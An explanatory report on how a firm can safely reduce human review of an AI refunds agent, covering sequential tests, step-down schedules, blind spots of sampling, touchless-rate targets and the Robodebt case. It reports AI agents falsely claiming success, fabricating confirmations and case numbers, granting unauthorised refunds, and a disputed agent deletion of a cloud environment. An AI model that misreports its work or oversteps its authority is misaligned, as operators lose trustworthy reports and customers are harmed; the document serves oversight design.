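This alarm reacts slowly after a long period with few errors. After one ordinary week, with 2 errors in 450 cases, only about a tenth of a cent is left, so a later jump in errors would take much longer to push the money up to $20. Zhou and colleagues build versions that also look for a change partway through. A simpler option is for the firm to start again with $1 each Monday and accept up to a 5% chance of a false alarm each week.

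The same method can show that it is safe to cut review. The firm bets that the error rate is 0.5% against the claim that it is 1% or more, so each wrong case halves the money and each right case multiplies it by 1.005. The bet would need about 600 right cases in a row to reach $20. A test with a fixed sample size needs only about 300, but it doesn't let the firm check the results at any time. At the agent's actual error rate of 0.56%, the bet takes about 2,600 cases on average to reach $20.

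Zhou and colleagues designed their tests for audits in which people choose cases where they expect the agent to fail. Suppose the firm requires at least 95% of refunds to be right in every customer group, and a reviewer suspects that the agent handles Portuguese messages badly. If a quarter of those refunds are wrong, a betting test set to that error rate would typically detect the problem after about 13 cases. In the researchers' experiments, the tests sometimes needed only 20 observations. But cases picked on suspicion can't show the agent's overall error rate. A clean audit doesn't prove much either, unless the auditor's way of choosing cases would eventually have found a failing group if there was one.

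*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates an average instead of testing a limit. Checking models judge every case, and the software sends people more of the cases where the human verdict is hard to predict. Every case has at least a small chance of human review, and weights correct for the uneven selection. The method produces a range for the average that stays valid however often the firm checks the results, so the firm can stop paying for human labels once the range is narrow enough.

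Gao and colleagues tested their method on votes from Chatbot Arena and needed about 870 human labels to get a range 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. That range is too wide to be useful for an agent that is wrong 1% of the time. Their method also assumes that the cases and verdicts come from a distribution that doesn't change, so the firm would have to start a new estimate after each update to the agent.

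Both methods treat the human verdict as correct. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, an agent that is wrong 3% of the time will have a recorded error rate of 1.8%, and the bet against 1% will stay near its starting value. The firm therefore has to lower its limit from 1% to 0.6% of reviewed cases.

### A schedule for the refunds agent

The invented firm could cut review in four stages. At every stage, people review the 1,000 cases below the confidence threshold. The table uses an assumed catch rate of 60% throughout. It leaves out the 1,500 large refunds and policy exceptions that always go to a person under the break-even rule. Reviewing them would add at most 75 hours a week and stop more errors.

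| Stage | Cases above the threshold that people review | Reviews a week | Hours | Cost | Escaped errors a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 10,000 | 500 | $20,000 | 40 |
| 2 | Half, at random | 5,500 | 275 | $11,000 | 55 |
| 3 | One in five, at random | 2,800 | 140 | $5,600 | 64 |
| 4 | One in twenty, at random | 1,450 | 73 | $2,900 | 69 |

By stage 4 the firm saves $17,100 a week and lets through about 29 more errors, which is about $600 saved per extra error. That is a good trade if an error costs $180 on average, as in the earlier example with three classes of refund. It would not be if some of the extra errors were severe, so large refunds need approval before payment at every stage.

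The firm moves down a stage only if all of these conditions hold:

- The agent has spent at least four weeks at the current stage.
- The bet that it is safe to cut review has reached $20, using the lower limit of 0.6%.
- Reviewers have caught at least half of the planted errors over those four weeks. At 50 a week, that is 100 out of 200.
- The firm has found the cause of every severe error and fixed it.

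With the lower limit, the bet needs about 4,300 reviewed cases on average. Collecting them takes half a week at stage 1, a week at stage 2 and two and a half weeks at stage 3, so the four-week minimum will usually determine how long each stage lasts. The agent would reach stage 4 after twelve weeks at the earliest. Vercel moved from its first phase to unreviewed merges faster, but a code repository has tests, and its changes are easy to reverse.

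Some events bring back review at once, without waiting for any statistics:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model or model version | Stage 1 for every case the new version handles |
| A new prompt or returns policy | Stage 1 for the types of refund it affects, stage 2 for the rest |
| A new tool | Stage 1 for every refund that uses it |
| A new customer group | Stage 1 for that group, with a separate record |
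| A severe error, whoever finds it | Stage 1 for that type of refund the same day, plus a recheck of recent similar cases |
| The weekly alarm reaches $20 | Stage 1 until the firm finds the cause |
| The catch rate falls below half | No more cuts until review improves |

A new model needs this treatment because the cuts were based on the old model's record. Returning all 10,000 cases to stage 1 for one week costs $17,100 more than staying at stage 4, so doing this for monthly updates would add about $205,000 a year. The firm can spend less by giving the new version one refund in ten at first and reviewing all of those, which takes 50 hours a week. If 5% of those 1,000 refunds were wrong, reviewers who catch only 60% of errors would still find about 30 of the 50, enough to notice the problem.

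The alarm is meant to catch changes that nobody announces. If the error rate above the threshold jumped to 5% at stage 4, the adjusted alarm would take about 140 sampled cases, or two days, to go off, and about 140 wrong refunds would go out first. Dodge's rule of returning to full checking after one error would restore full review after about 33 sampled cases. But reviewers find one or two errors in an ordinary week's sample, so that rule would bring back full review nearly every week.

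### Having enough people to step back up

Returning every case to stage 1 takes 500 hours of review a week, and a firm at stage 4 may have kept only three or four of its 14 reviewers. If it orders full review anyway, the reviewers will skim, and more cases will be marked as reviewed without being properly checked. The firm should therefore decide beforehand what it will do instead, such as going back to the previous version of the agent, holding refunds until someone can check them, or limiting how many cases the agent closes in a day. Keeping some former reviewers in practice also helps, since they will have to judge cases at short notice.

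As a last resort in this situation, the military standards allow the buyer to stop accepting the goods. If defects lead to long periods of full inspection, *MIL-STD-1916*, a different US military standard, lets the government refuse goods until the supplier removes the causes. Its two conditions for relaxing tightened inspection are also worth copying. Inspectors need a long enough run without defects, and the supplier must have corrected the cause. If a firm that uses an agent for refunds required only a clean run, it could return to sampling because a faulty product had sold out, and the agent would make the same mistake with the next faulty product.

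## What a sample does not show

The hypothetical refunds firm can use its 450 sampled reviews a week to estimate how often its agent is wrong in cases that nobody else checks. It can't easily learn whether those errors all happened in one afternoon, which customers they affected, or how bad the worst one was. Some errors look correct to anyone who opens the case, so a larger sample wouldn't reveal them.

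Signals other than review can find many of these errors, but every one of them has its own blind spot.

| Error a sample misses | Signal that can find it | What that signal misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rare severe errors | Complaints | Harm that the customer doesn't know about |
| Bursts | Reversals, counted by the hour | Errors in the customer's favour |
| Small groups with high error rates | Appeals, counted by group | Groups that rarely appeal |
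| Patterns across cases | Limits on totals | Amounts spread over several accounts |
| Errors absent from the record | Account reconciliation | Misread facts that match the accounts |
| Slow change in cases or policy | Outcome follow-up | Refused customers who simply leave |
| Errors found too late | Reversals while payments are on hold | Actions that nobody can take back |

### Rare severe errors

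The refunds agent makes 2 severe errors a week. The confidence score misses both, and each has a 5% chance of landing in the random sample. If reviewers catch half the errors they see, they find 2.5% of the severe ones, an average of one every 20 weeks.

The firm has about an even chance of going a quarter without finding a severe error, and a 7% chance of going a year. To find one every four weeks on average, it would have to sample 25% of the 9,000 high-scoring cases, at $4,500 a week instead of $900. Sending every refund of $1,000 or more to a person helps only if the severe errors involve a lot of money. That rule would not flag a $30 refund in which the agent emailed one customer's order history to another.

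A disputed case at Amazon shows how much damage one action can do. Four people told the Financial Times that a customer-facing system at Amazon's cloud business was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes. According to The Decoder, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon rejects this account. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* quotes the company as saying that the event affected one service in one of its two regions in mainland China, and was caused by an engineer using a role with overly broad permissions.

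On either account, tighter permissions could have prevented the deletion. Reviewing 5% of the agent's actions the next day would probably have missed it, and would have come too late to prevent it.

An outage is obvious, and complaints reveal severe refund errors when the customer can see the damage, such as an account that the agent wrongly closed. But a customer whose order history went to a stranger may never find out.

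### Bursts

If the refunds agent works around the clock, it closes about 60 cases an hour, of which about 54 score above the threshold. If a database fault makes a quarter of those 54 wrong for one hour, that is about 13 errors, and a 5% sample will contain none of them about half the time. Reviewers who catch half the errors they see will find none of the 13 about seven times in ten. If they do find one, it will look like any other error in that week's sample.

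Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. When the fault began on 5 August 2025, it affected about 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.

Anthropic's benchmarks and spot checks missed the fault, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Users complained from early August, but at first the company couldn't tell their reports from normal variation in feedback. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. A firm that sampled cases at random might have noticed a fault that lasted a month, but probably not one that lasted only for that worst hour.

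Reversals are refunds that staff cancel or that the firm changes after a customer objects. The firm records them for all 10,000 cases, so it can count them by the hour the agent made the decision. If 20 refunds a week normally end in a reversal, five from the same hour would stand out. Counting them by the hour of the reversal would hide this cluster, because customers notice mistakes over several days. An hour of overpayments would barely show up, since few customers object to getting too much.

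### Small groups

Suppose 20 of the 50 high-scoring errors affect the 200 customers who write in Portuguese. The agent is then wrong for 10% of these customers and 0.34% of everyone else, while the average stays at 0.56%. The weekly sample includes about one of these 20 errors. Over twelve weeks, reviewers who catch half the errors would find about six errors in 120 Portuguese cases. That is enough to notice the problem, but only if someone counts those cases separately.

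In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people to complete retail tasks, such as returning an order, with a customer-service agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with participants in the United States. Within that average, the success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The difference between dialects was still statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task.

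GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers chose many hard tasks, so a current refunds agent should succeed far more often. The study also included only 22 older speakers of African American Vernacular English, which makes the 19-point figure uncertain. But few firms record their customers' dialects, so even a carefully stratified sample wouldn't reveal a real gap of this kind. Testing with simulated customers wouldn't reliably reveal it either. Seshadri and colleagues found that AI models playing the customer were the worst stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

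Appeals can help if a firm knows which group each customer belongs to. If Portuguese speakers win 60% of their appeals and other customers win 20%, the agent is probably refusing too many Portuguese speakers. This works only if enough people in the group appeal.

### How few people complain or appeal

Some of the best figures come from American health insurance, because insurers have to report appeals to the government. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, covers private plans within Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. In 2024 these plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve care. Only 11.5% of the refusals were appealed, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

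This doesn't mean that four in five refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and KFF notes that some original requests may have lacked the right paperwork. But if even one in ten of the 3.6 million unappealed refusals was wrong, that is about 360,000 mistakes, nearly as many as the 380,000 that appeals corrected.

People appeal even less often when an insurer refuses to pay a bill after treatment. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov, the government's insurance website, denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks. Customers appealed at least 263,000 of those denials, or 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. Some unappealed denials are harmless, since insurers deny many claims for administrative reasons such as duplicate billing.

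Some people may also not appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal, and 40% believed they had a legal right to take a dispute to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

The share of refusals that people appealed in the Medicare plans ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Because appeal rates vary this much, the number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of mistakes unless the firm knows how readily its customers appeal. If the refunds firm moved its appeal form to a harder-to-find page, appeals would fall and the agent would seem to have improved.

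Suppose 20 of the refunds agent's 50 weekly high-scoring errors are wrong refusals. If 11.5% of those customers appeal, the firm hears from two or three a week, but if only 0.3% do, it hears from one about every four months. The other 30 errors are overpayments, which customers have little reason to report. Arguing over a refund is easier than arguing with a health insurer, but less money is usually at stake, so the true appeal rate for refunds could be higher or lower than these.

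### Patterns across cases

Some mistakes are visible only across several actions. Suppose the agent may grant a goodwill credit of up to $15, and one customer asks for and gets a credit every week for ten weeks. Each credit is within the policy, so a reviewer who sees one will rightly approve it. A 5% sample has a 9% chance of including two or more of the ten, and even then the reviewer would have to notice that they went to the same customer. Reviewing every case wouldn't solve this unless the reviewer could see the account's history.

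The same thing can happen across all customers at once. If the agent refuses 1,500 of its 10,000 weekly cases and starts paying an average of $3 more on the other 8,500, the firm loses $25,500 a week, even if every refund is within the agent's discretion.

Documented examples are hard to find. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* summarises a CNBC report about a customer-service agent that granted unauthorised refunds to get positive reviews, but it gives no amounts or dates. An agent with that aim would tend to become more generous over time, though each customer might still seem to deserve the refund.

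As with refunds split to stay under an approval limit, the remedy is to cap the total, for example at $50 of credits per customer per quarter, with a daily limit on credits to all customers. A customer can get around the per-customer cap by opening more accounts, and the daily limit has to be high enough for a busy day after a holiday. Neither limit helps customers whom the agent wrongly refuses.

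### Errors absent from the record

Reviewers usually judge a case from the agent's own account of it. If the agent writes that it issued a refund but the payment never went through, the case can look perfect.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses "false success" for cases where an agent fails a task but says it succeeded. The study used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents built on eight families of models. The simulation kept a database, so Advani could check whether the agents had done what they claimed. The agents failed in about 22% of both the airline and the retail conversations. In nearly half of those failures, or about one conversation in ten, the agent told the customer that the job was done. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

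In the telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could independently check the result, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. The customer's ability to check may explain the low rate, but Advani does not conclude this because the study had only one setting of this kind, with just 15 false successes.

Advani also asked five AI models to read the conversations and say whether the agent had succeeded. None reached an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task description, because they took confident closing messages as evidence of success. A much simpler program, trained on which words appeared in the conversations, did better. The 10% of conversations it ranked as most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best AI judge. But half of the conversations it flagged were fine, and it did much worse when trained on airline cases and tested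 on retail ones. Advani didn't test human reviewers, but a person who reads only the conversation would see the same confident closing message.

An agent can also create records that support its own false claims. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that said it could see a reservation page without having taken the snapshot it needed. It then put two real events in the user's calendar, with a reservation number and the status "confirmed". The study's AI judge generally recognised false claims by comparing them with the agent's tool calls, but a firm would have to test its own judge before deciding whether to rely on it. CX Foundation (2026) reports a case involving a real customer, in which a support agent gave an invented case number, then admitted that it hadn't created a ticket.

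Account reconciliation cheaply finds refunds that the agent misreported. Each night, a program compares the refunds the agent reported with the payments that left the firm's bank account, and flags any that don't match. It covers every case and doesn't rely on the agent's explanation. But it can't detect when the agent has misread a fact. If the agent mistakes a photo of an old, scratched kettle for the new one the customer bought, the log, the order record and the bank statement all show the same $90 refund, and only the warehouse worker who opens the parcel will see the mistake.

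### Slow change in cases or policy

An agent can get worse gradually. Suppose the number of high-scoring errors rises by 5 a week, from 50 to 100 over ten weeks. By then the agent has made 275 more errors than it would have at its old rate. The number in the weekly sample rises only from 2 or 3 to about 5, and reviewers catch half of those, so no week looks much different from the one before.

The problem is worse when the written policy is out of date. If the agent and its reviewers consult the same page, they make the same mistake, and the reviewers approve it.

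Amazon says that in one of several outages on its shopping site in early 2026, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company disputes that AI was the cause, and says that none of the outages involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) cites Financial Times reporting that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting for which Amazon had prepared the document. Amazon says the newspaper has since corrected some of its claims. By Amazon's account of the outage, a reviewer who checked the advice against the wiki page would have found nothing wrong, because the page itself was outdated.

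Following up on outcomes can expose such errors. The refunds firm could pick 50 random cases a month and look at them again after 60 days to check whether the item came back in the condition the customer described, whether the customer's bank reversed a charge, and whether the manager who owns the returns policy would make the same decision today. The results would describe the agent as it was two months earlier, and 50 cases will often contain no errors. They would also reveal little about customers who were refused and left without complaining.

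### Errors found after the money has moved

If a firm finds an error in a sample of paid refunds, it can correct that case and look for the cause, but by then it will have paid out on similar mistakes.

Customers sometimes discover an agent's mistake before the company does. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline had no such policy and refused the claim. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. In 2025 a support bot at the coding-tool company Cursor told a developer that each subscription covered only one device. The bot had made this up, and the claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News before the company corrected it.

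Firms that watch their systems closely can take weeks to fix a fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an error that made the coding agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning, so that it seemed forgetful. The error got past several human and automated code reviews and the company's tests. Anthropic investigated after users complained, and then took over a week to find the cause. Together with the 2025 account, this gives dates for four faults.

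| Fault | Began | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests going to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Agent discarding its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short, which hurt coding | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The refunds agent closes about 21,000 cases in 15 days. A one-day hold on payments, like Meta's delay before merging code, would give reviewers time to check that day's sample and staff time to cancel the refunds affected by any fault they find. Cancelling a refund during the hold would cost the firm almost nothing. The hold wouldn't help with a promise the agent has already made to a customer, or with a fault that takes longer than a day to notice.

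### More traffic, more missed errors

If traffic grows and the agent's error rate stays the same, the number of errors grows in proportion. The firm's reports may not show this increase, because they usually give a rate. The firm may also keep its sample at 450 cases a week, because estimating a rate takes no more reviews at higher traffic. Reviewers then find about the same number of severe errors each year, even though the agent makes more of them.

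| Cases a week | Severe errors a year | Found with 450 reviews a week | Found with a 5% sample | Weekly cost of the 5% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 104 | 2.6 | 2.6 | $900 |
| 20,000 | 208 | 2.6 | 5.2 | $1,800 |
| 100,000 | 1,040 | 2.6 | 26 | $9,000 |

If the firm kept the sample at 5% at 100,000 cases a week, it would find a severe error about every two weeks instead of every 20, so it could fix the cause sooner. The sample would also include about 27 cases from any one hour and 100 a week from customers who write in Portuguese, enough to reveal many bursts of errors and problems affecting small groups. But the firm would still find only one severe error in 40 and miss the other 1,014 a year.

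## Touchless-rate targets and the pressure to cut review

Many firms set a target for the share of cases they complete with no human involvement, called the touchless rate or straight-through processing rate. A manager can raise this rate by improving the agent or by checking less of its work, and the rate alone doesn't show which happened.

The term "straight-through processing" comes from securities trading and payments. Clerks used to type the details of a share trade into one system after another before the buyer got the shares and the seller got the money. A trade goes straight through if computers carry it from order to settlement without anyone retyping or correcting it. Banks use the term for payments that no clerk has to fix because of a wrong account number or a missing code. A trade that nobody touched has still passed an independent check, because the buyer's record has to match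 the seller's in settlement, but a refund that an AI agent pays without review may not have passed any.

### Who counts what

Departments that pay suppliers' invoices publish the most figures, but they don't agree on a definition. Scheer (2026), in conference slides on benchmarks for these departments, defines the straight-through rate as the share of invoices processed "without manual intervention" and the touchless rate as the share requiring "zero human intervention". For a company that sells products and automated at least a year ago, the slides set the threshold for an excellent rate at 85% for straight-through and 80% for touchless, although the two definitions sound identical.

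Estimates of the typical rate vary too. Quadient's *Which accounts payable automation trends will matter most in 2026?* puts the average share of invoices that no person handles at 32.6%. Amazon Business's *Spend management*, citing the benchmarking organisation APQC, gives under 40% for the worst performers and 60 to 80% for the best. Quadient's average firm would be among the worst performers on that scale. Both companies sell to accounts payable departments and benefit if readers think their own department is behind.

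*State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026), by the research firm Ardent Partners, reports that 18.4% of invoices are exceptions, meaning they have a problem that needs to be resolved. The other 81.6% are not necessarily touchless, because a person may still have to enter or approve them.

The American insurer Travelers says that more than half of its claims are eligible for straight-through processing. Coverager's *Travelers reports fourth quarter and full year results* adds that two-thirds of eligible customers choose it, so probably a little over a third of claims are processed this way.

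The lending company Upstart reports that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". Fintool's *Upstart Reports Strong Q3 2025 Results and Provides Q4 2025 Outlook* (2025) gives the figure as 91% of 428,000 funded loans, which excludes rejected and abandoned applications. If applications that need human attention are less likely to end in a loan, the automated share of all applications is lower. The phrase "by Upstart" also does not rule out intervention by staff at a partner bank.

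Customer-service teams often count conversations that never reach staff, whether the customer got what they needed or gave up.

These figures measure how often people were involved, not how often the untouched cases were wrong. How a firm defines "touched" also affects how much it reviews. In the invented refunds example, 1,000 of the 10,000 weekly cases go to people before payment, so the touchless rate is 90%. If the firm also counts the 450 cases in its random sample as touched, the rate falls to 85.5%, and a manager with a target can gain 4.5 points by ending the sampling.

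### How a target lowers review without a decision

Suppose the invented firm sets a touchless-rate target of 95%. Nobody proposes to cut review, but several small changes would each bring the rate closer to the target or save reviewers' time.

The person who runs the agent might lower the confidence threshold from 90% to about 84%, reasoning that most cases just below 90% are right. A team leader might decide that a return up to a week late is no longer doubtful. An engineer might set the queue to pay any refund that has waited a day, to avoid keeping customers waiting. If one of the two reviewers then goes on holiday, more refunds might be paid without review. When another employee leaves, the remaining staff might cut the sample, because no customer is waiting for it.

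| Change | Cases that lose review | Wrong cases among them | Touchless rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold falls from 90% to 84% | 500 | 19 | 95% |
| 300 late returns leave the queue | 300 | 15 | 93% |
| Timer pays what one reviewer can't reach | 280 | 14 | 92.8% |
| Sample shrinks from 450 to 150 | 300 | 1 or 2 | 90% |

Each row starts from the firm's normal week. In the third row, the rate improves because a reviewer is away. Cutting the sample doesn't change the rate, but it hides the effect of the other changes by raising the chance that a week's sample contains no errors from 8% to about 43%.

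Each change has a reasonable explanation, but these are silent cuts because nobody has to justify them. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with AI agents. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, review coverage fell while the company was pursuing an output target, but AI tools were multiplying the number of code changes anyway, so the target may not have been the cause.

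### Vendors paid by the resolution

Some vendors of customer-service agents charge for each case the agent resolves and nothing for a case it passes to a person. Intercom launched its Fin agent on these terms in 2023, at 99 cents a resolution. The vendor earns more if it improves the agent, but it also earns more if the agent escalates fewer cases, even when it should have escalated more.

If the refunds firm pays $1 per resolution and lowers its threshold to 84%, the vendor gains $500 a week from the 500 extra cases. The firm saves $1,000 on reviews and pays the vendor $500, so it also appears to gain $500. Neither figure includes the cost of the 19 wrong refunds that no longer reach a reviewer.

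The definition of a resolution also matters. Intercom has counted a case as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer helped or left without asking for more help. Under a rule like that, a vendor can bill for a case in which the customer accepts a wrong refusal, or a payment that is $40 too high, and leaves.

A buyer can limit the problem in the contract by keeping control of the threshold, reclaiming the fee for any case that a customer reopens or a reviewer later finds wrong, and paying a smaller fee when the agent correctly hands a case over. The buyer can reclaim fees only for errors that somebody finds, so it still needs to review a sample of cases.

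### McKinsey's figure for the cost of oversight

Firms also want a higher touchless rate because reviewers are expensive. *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), by the consulting firm McKinsey, claims that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an AI agent on customer-service tasks in banking, while computing charges for the model are often only 20 to 25%. McKinsey doesn't say how many agents it examined or how it measured their costs.

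The 70 to 75% figure for oversight is a share of variable costs, so it excludes fixed costs such as infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. In a McKinsey example, an agent that signs up 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number raises the cost to $15,000 to $20,000. The extra customers add about $5,000, so variable costs are a third to a half of the total at the lower volume. If oversight were 70 to 75% of those variable costs, it would be roughly 23 to 38% of the total. This assumes that the agent in the example and the one behind the 70 to 75% figure have similar costs, which McKinsey doesn't claim.

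A high oversight share also doesn't mean that a firm reviews too much. When the invented refunds firm reviews 10% of cases at $2 each, oversight costs 20 cents per case. If computing costs 7 cents per case, oversight is 74% of the variable cost. If the price of computing halves, that share rises to 85%, even though reviewers do the same work.

McKinsey advises firms to simplify review and to redesign their work so that fewer cases need it. In The Business Times, the software vendor's officer used the cost figure to argue that banks shouldn't require approval too broadly. He also asked for evidence of where reviewers catch serious problems and where they only add delay, which the figure can't provide. Oversight seems affordable, given McKinsey's estimate that agents can cut the cost of opening a bank account from about $50–$150 per customer to about $10–$30, even with two to four teams of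 people overseeing the work.

### The case for a target

Firms have good reasons to want more touchless cases. Customers get their money sooner, and software applies rules consistently. BCG's *How Retail Banks Can Put Agentic AI to Work* lists speed, consistency and easier auditing among the benefits, along with freeing staff for exceptions and work that needs judgement. BCG, like McKinsey, sells advice on automation.

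Ardent Partners found that the best 20% of departments process more than 1.8 times as many invoices straight through as the rest. They also pay 79% less per invoice and finish 79% faster, but this comparison is partly circular because Ardent Partners picks the best 20% by cost and speed. Their exception rate is also 47% lower, and their staff spend about half as much time on suppliers' questions. These two findings are better evidence because neither measure is used to pick the group. Amazon Business cites benchmark error rates of about 2% for the worst performers and under 0.5% for the best. The best performers may have cleaner invoices or better staff, so the figures don't show that removing people reduced errors.

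A target can also lead a firm to fix the problems that send cases to a person. Ardent Partners reports that 57% of suppliers can now send invoices electronically, which it says helps raise the touchless rate. If refund requests often lack an order number, the refunds firm can make it a required field on its form, which raises the rate without removing a check from a case that needs one.

Automation does seem to reduce the need for staff. Travelers' chief executive said that the company had a third fewer people in its claims call centres and would merge four centres into two (Carrier Management, 2026). It is less certain that the remaining staff do better work. An article from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks argues, without data, that they may do worse, because when a chatbot takes the easy requests, staff deal with frustrated customers and complicated problems all day, and after a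 couple of months they tire and make more mistakes. The effect on reviewers could go either way, because hard cases are more tiring but also contain more errors, and reviewers are more likely to notice errors when they are more common.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a savings target depends on removing manual checks, although it used fixed rules rather than an AI agent. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called it "a system of business rules", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

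For years, the Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, had compared the income people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. It manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), a human was involved in every investigation.

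In 2015 the government adopted a package of measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from a new version of this process. The department would examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and send people letters asking them to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread their income evenly over the period the employer had reported and calculated a debt.

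This averaging didn't fit the law, which based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. In an invented example, someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and truthfully declares no income for the other half. Their employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed.

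The department had evidence of the problem before Robodebt began. Its own 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from those staff had calculated manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected to use averaging on most of the others.

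Australia's Department of Human Services didn't properly evaluate the pilots of its online debt system, known as Robodebt, before the full launch in September 2016. It went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as it had previously reviewed in a year. The royal commission found that minimising contact with staff was vital to the expected savings, and that the department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on income averaging.

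Newspapers were already reporting debts that were demonstrably wrong, demands that reached families at Christmas, and a young man's suicide. A tribunal set aside some debts because averaging couldn't prove them. The department corrected those individual cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, in part because the tribunal didn't publish them. The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

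The savings target was also based on a bad estimate. Officials assumed that hundreds of thousands of differences in the records were all debts to collect. But the differences often had innocent explanations, and the manual reviews had probably already recovered most of the money. The department also had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. A firm can make the same mistake in its estimate if it assumes that automating every case will save as much per case as automating the easiest ones.

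IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding that removing people was "a key factor in the harm it did". But keeping staff would not have been enough by itself. In a manual version the department ran in 2015, staff relied on the same income data when someone didn't reply. The old reviews protected people because officers looked for evidence of what each person had earned. Staff who merely applied the averaging rule would have reached the same wrong answers as the software.

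### Setting a target without losing the checks

A firm can avoid rewarding its managers for missed errors by reporting the touchless rate next to an estimate of escaped errors. The hypothetical refunds firm could also add up the two costs. The table assumes that reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see and that an escaped error costs $180 on average.

| Touchless rate | Weekly reviews | Escaped errors | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total |
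|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4,000 | 52 | $8,000 | $9,400 | $17,400 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 70 | $2,000 | $12,600 | $14,600 |
| 95% | 500 | 81 | $1,000 | $14,600 | $15,600 |
| 98% | 200 | 88 | $400 | $15,800 | $16,200 |

A manager with a touchless-rate target would choose the bottom row, but the total cost is lowest at 90%. Severe errors need their own limit, whatever the total cost.

The estimate of escaped errors is too imprecise to reveal a small loosening of the threshold. Over twelve weeks, the firm's sample of 450 cases a week would contain about 30 errors at the old threshold and 39 at the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The firm should therefore sample the newly released cases separately whenever someone lowers the threshold. Reviewing 200 of those 500 cases costs $400, and the 200 should include seven or eight wrong refunds, compared with about one if they had the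 same error rate as the rest.

The firm should fix the minimum sample as a number of cases and reserve reviewer hours for it. If too few reviewers remain to complete the sample, the firm should stop raising the touchless rate until it has replaced those who left. Sampled cases should count as touchless, so that nobody can raise the rate by checking fewer. The firm should exclude cases paid automatically when a timer runs out from the touchless rate and report them separately as unreviewed.

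Whoever earns a bonus for automation shouldn't control the threshold, the list of doubtful cases, the timer or the sample. They can propose changes under the firm's written step-down rules, and someone responsible for quality can approve them. An approver blamed only for errors will tend to keep too much review, so the firm should also judge that person on total cost.

Robodebt shows how such a separation can fail. The Department of Social Services, the policy department, warned that averaging would require a change in the law. According to the Attorney-General's Department, officials at Human Services responded by removing the word "averaging" and similar terms from their draft. Ministers then approved a proposal that said the way income was assessed would not change. An approver at the refunds firm therefore needs to see the actual change and a sample of the cases it affects, and needs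 the power to block the change.

The commission also recommended that the departments record the basis for their savings assumptions, including the source of the data. Likewise, before setting a 95% target, the refunds firm could write down which 500 cases it expects to stop reviewing, how many of them are wrong and how it knows.
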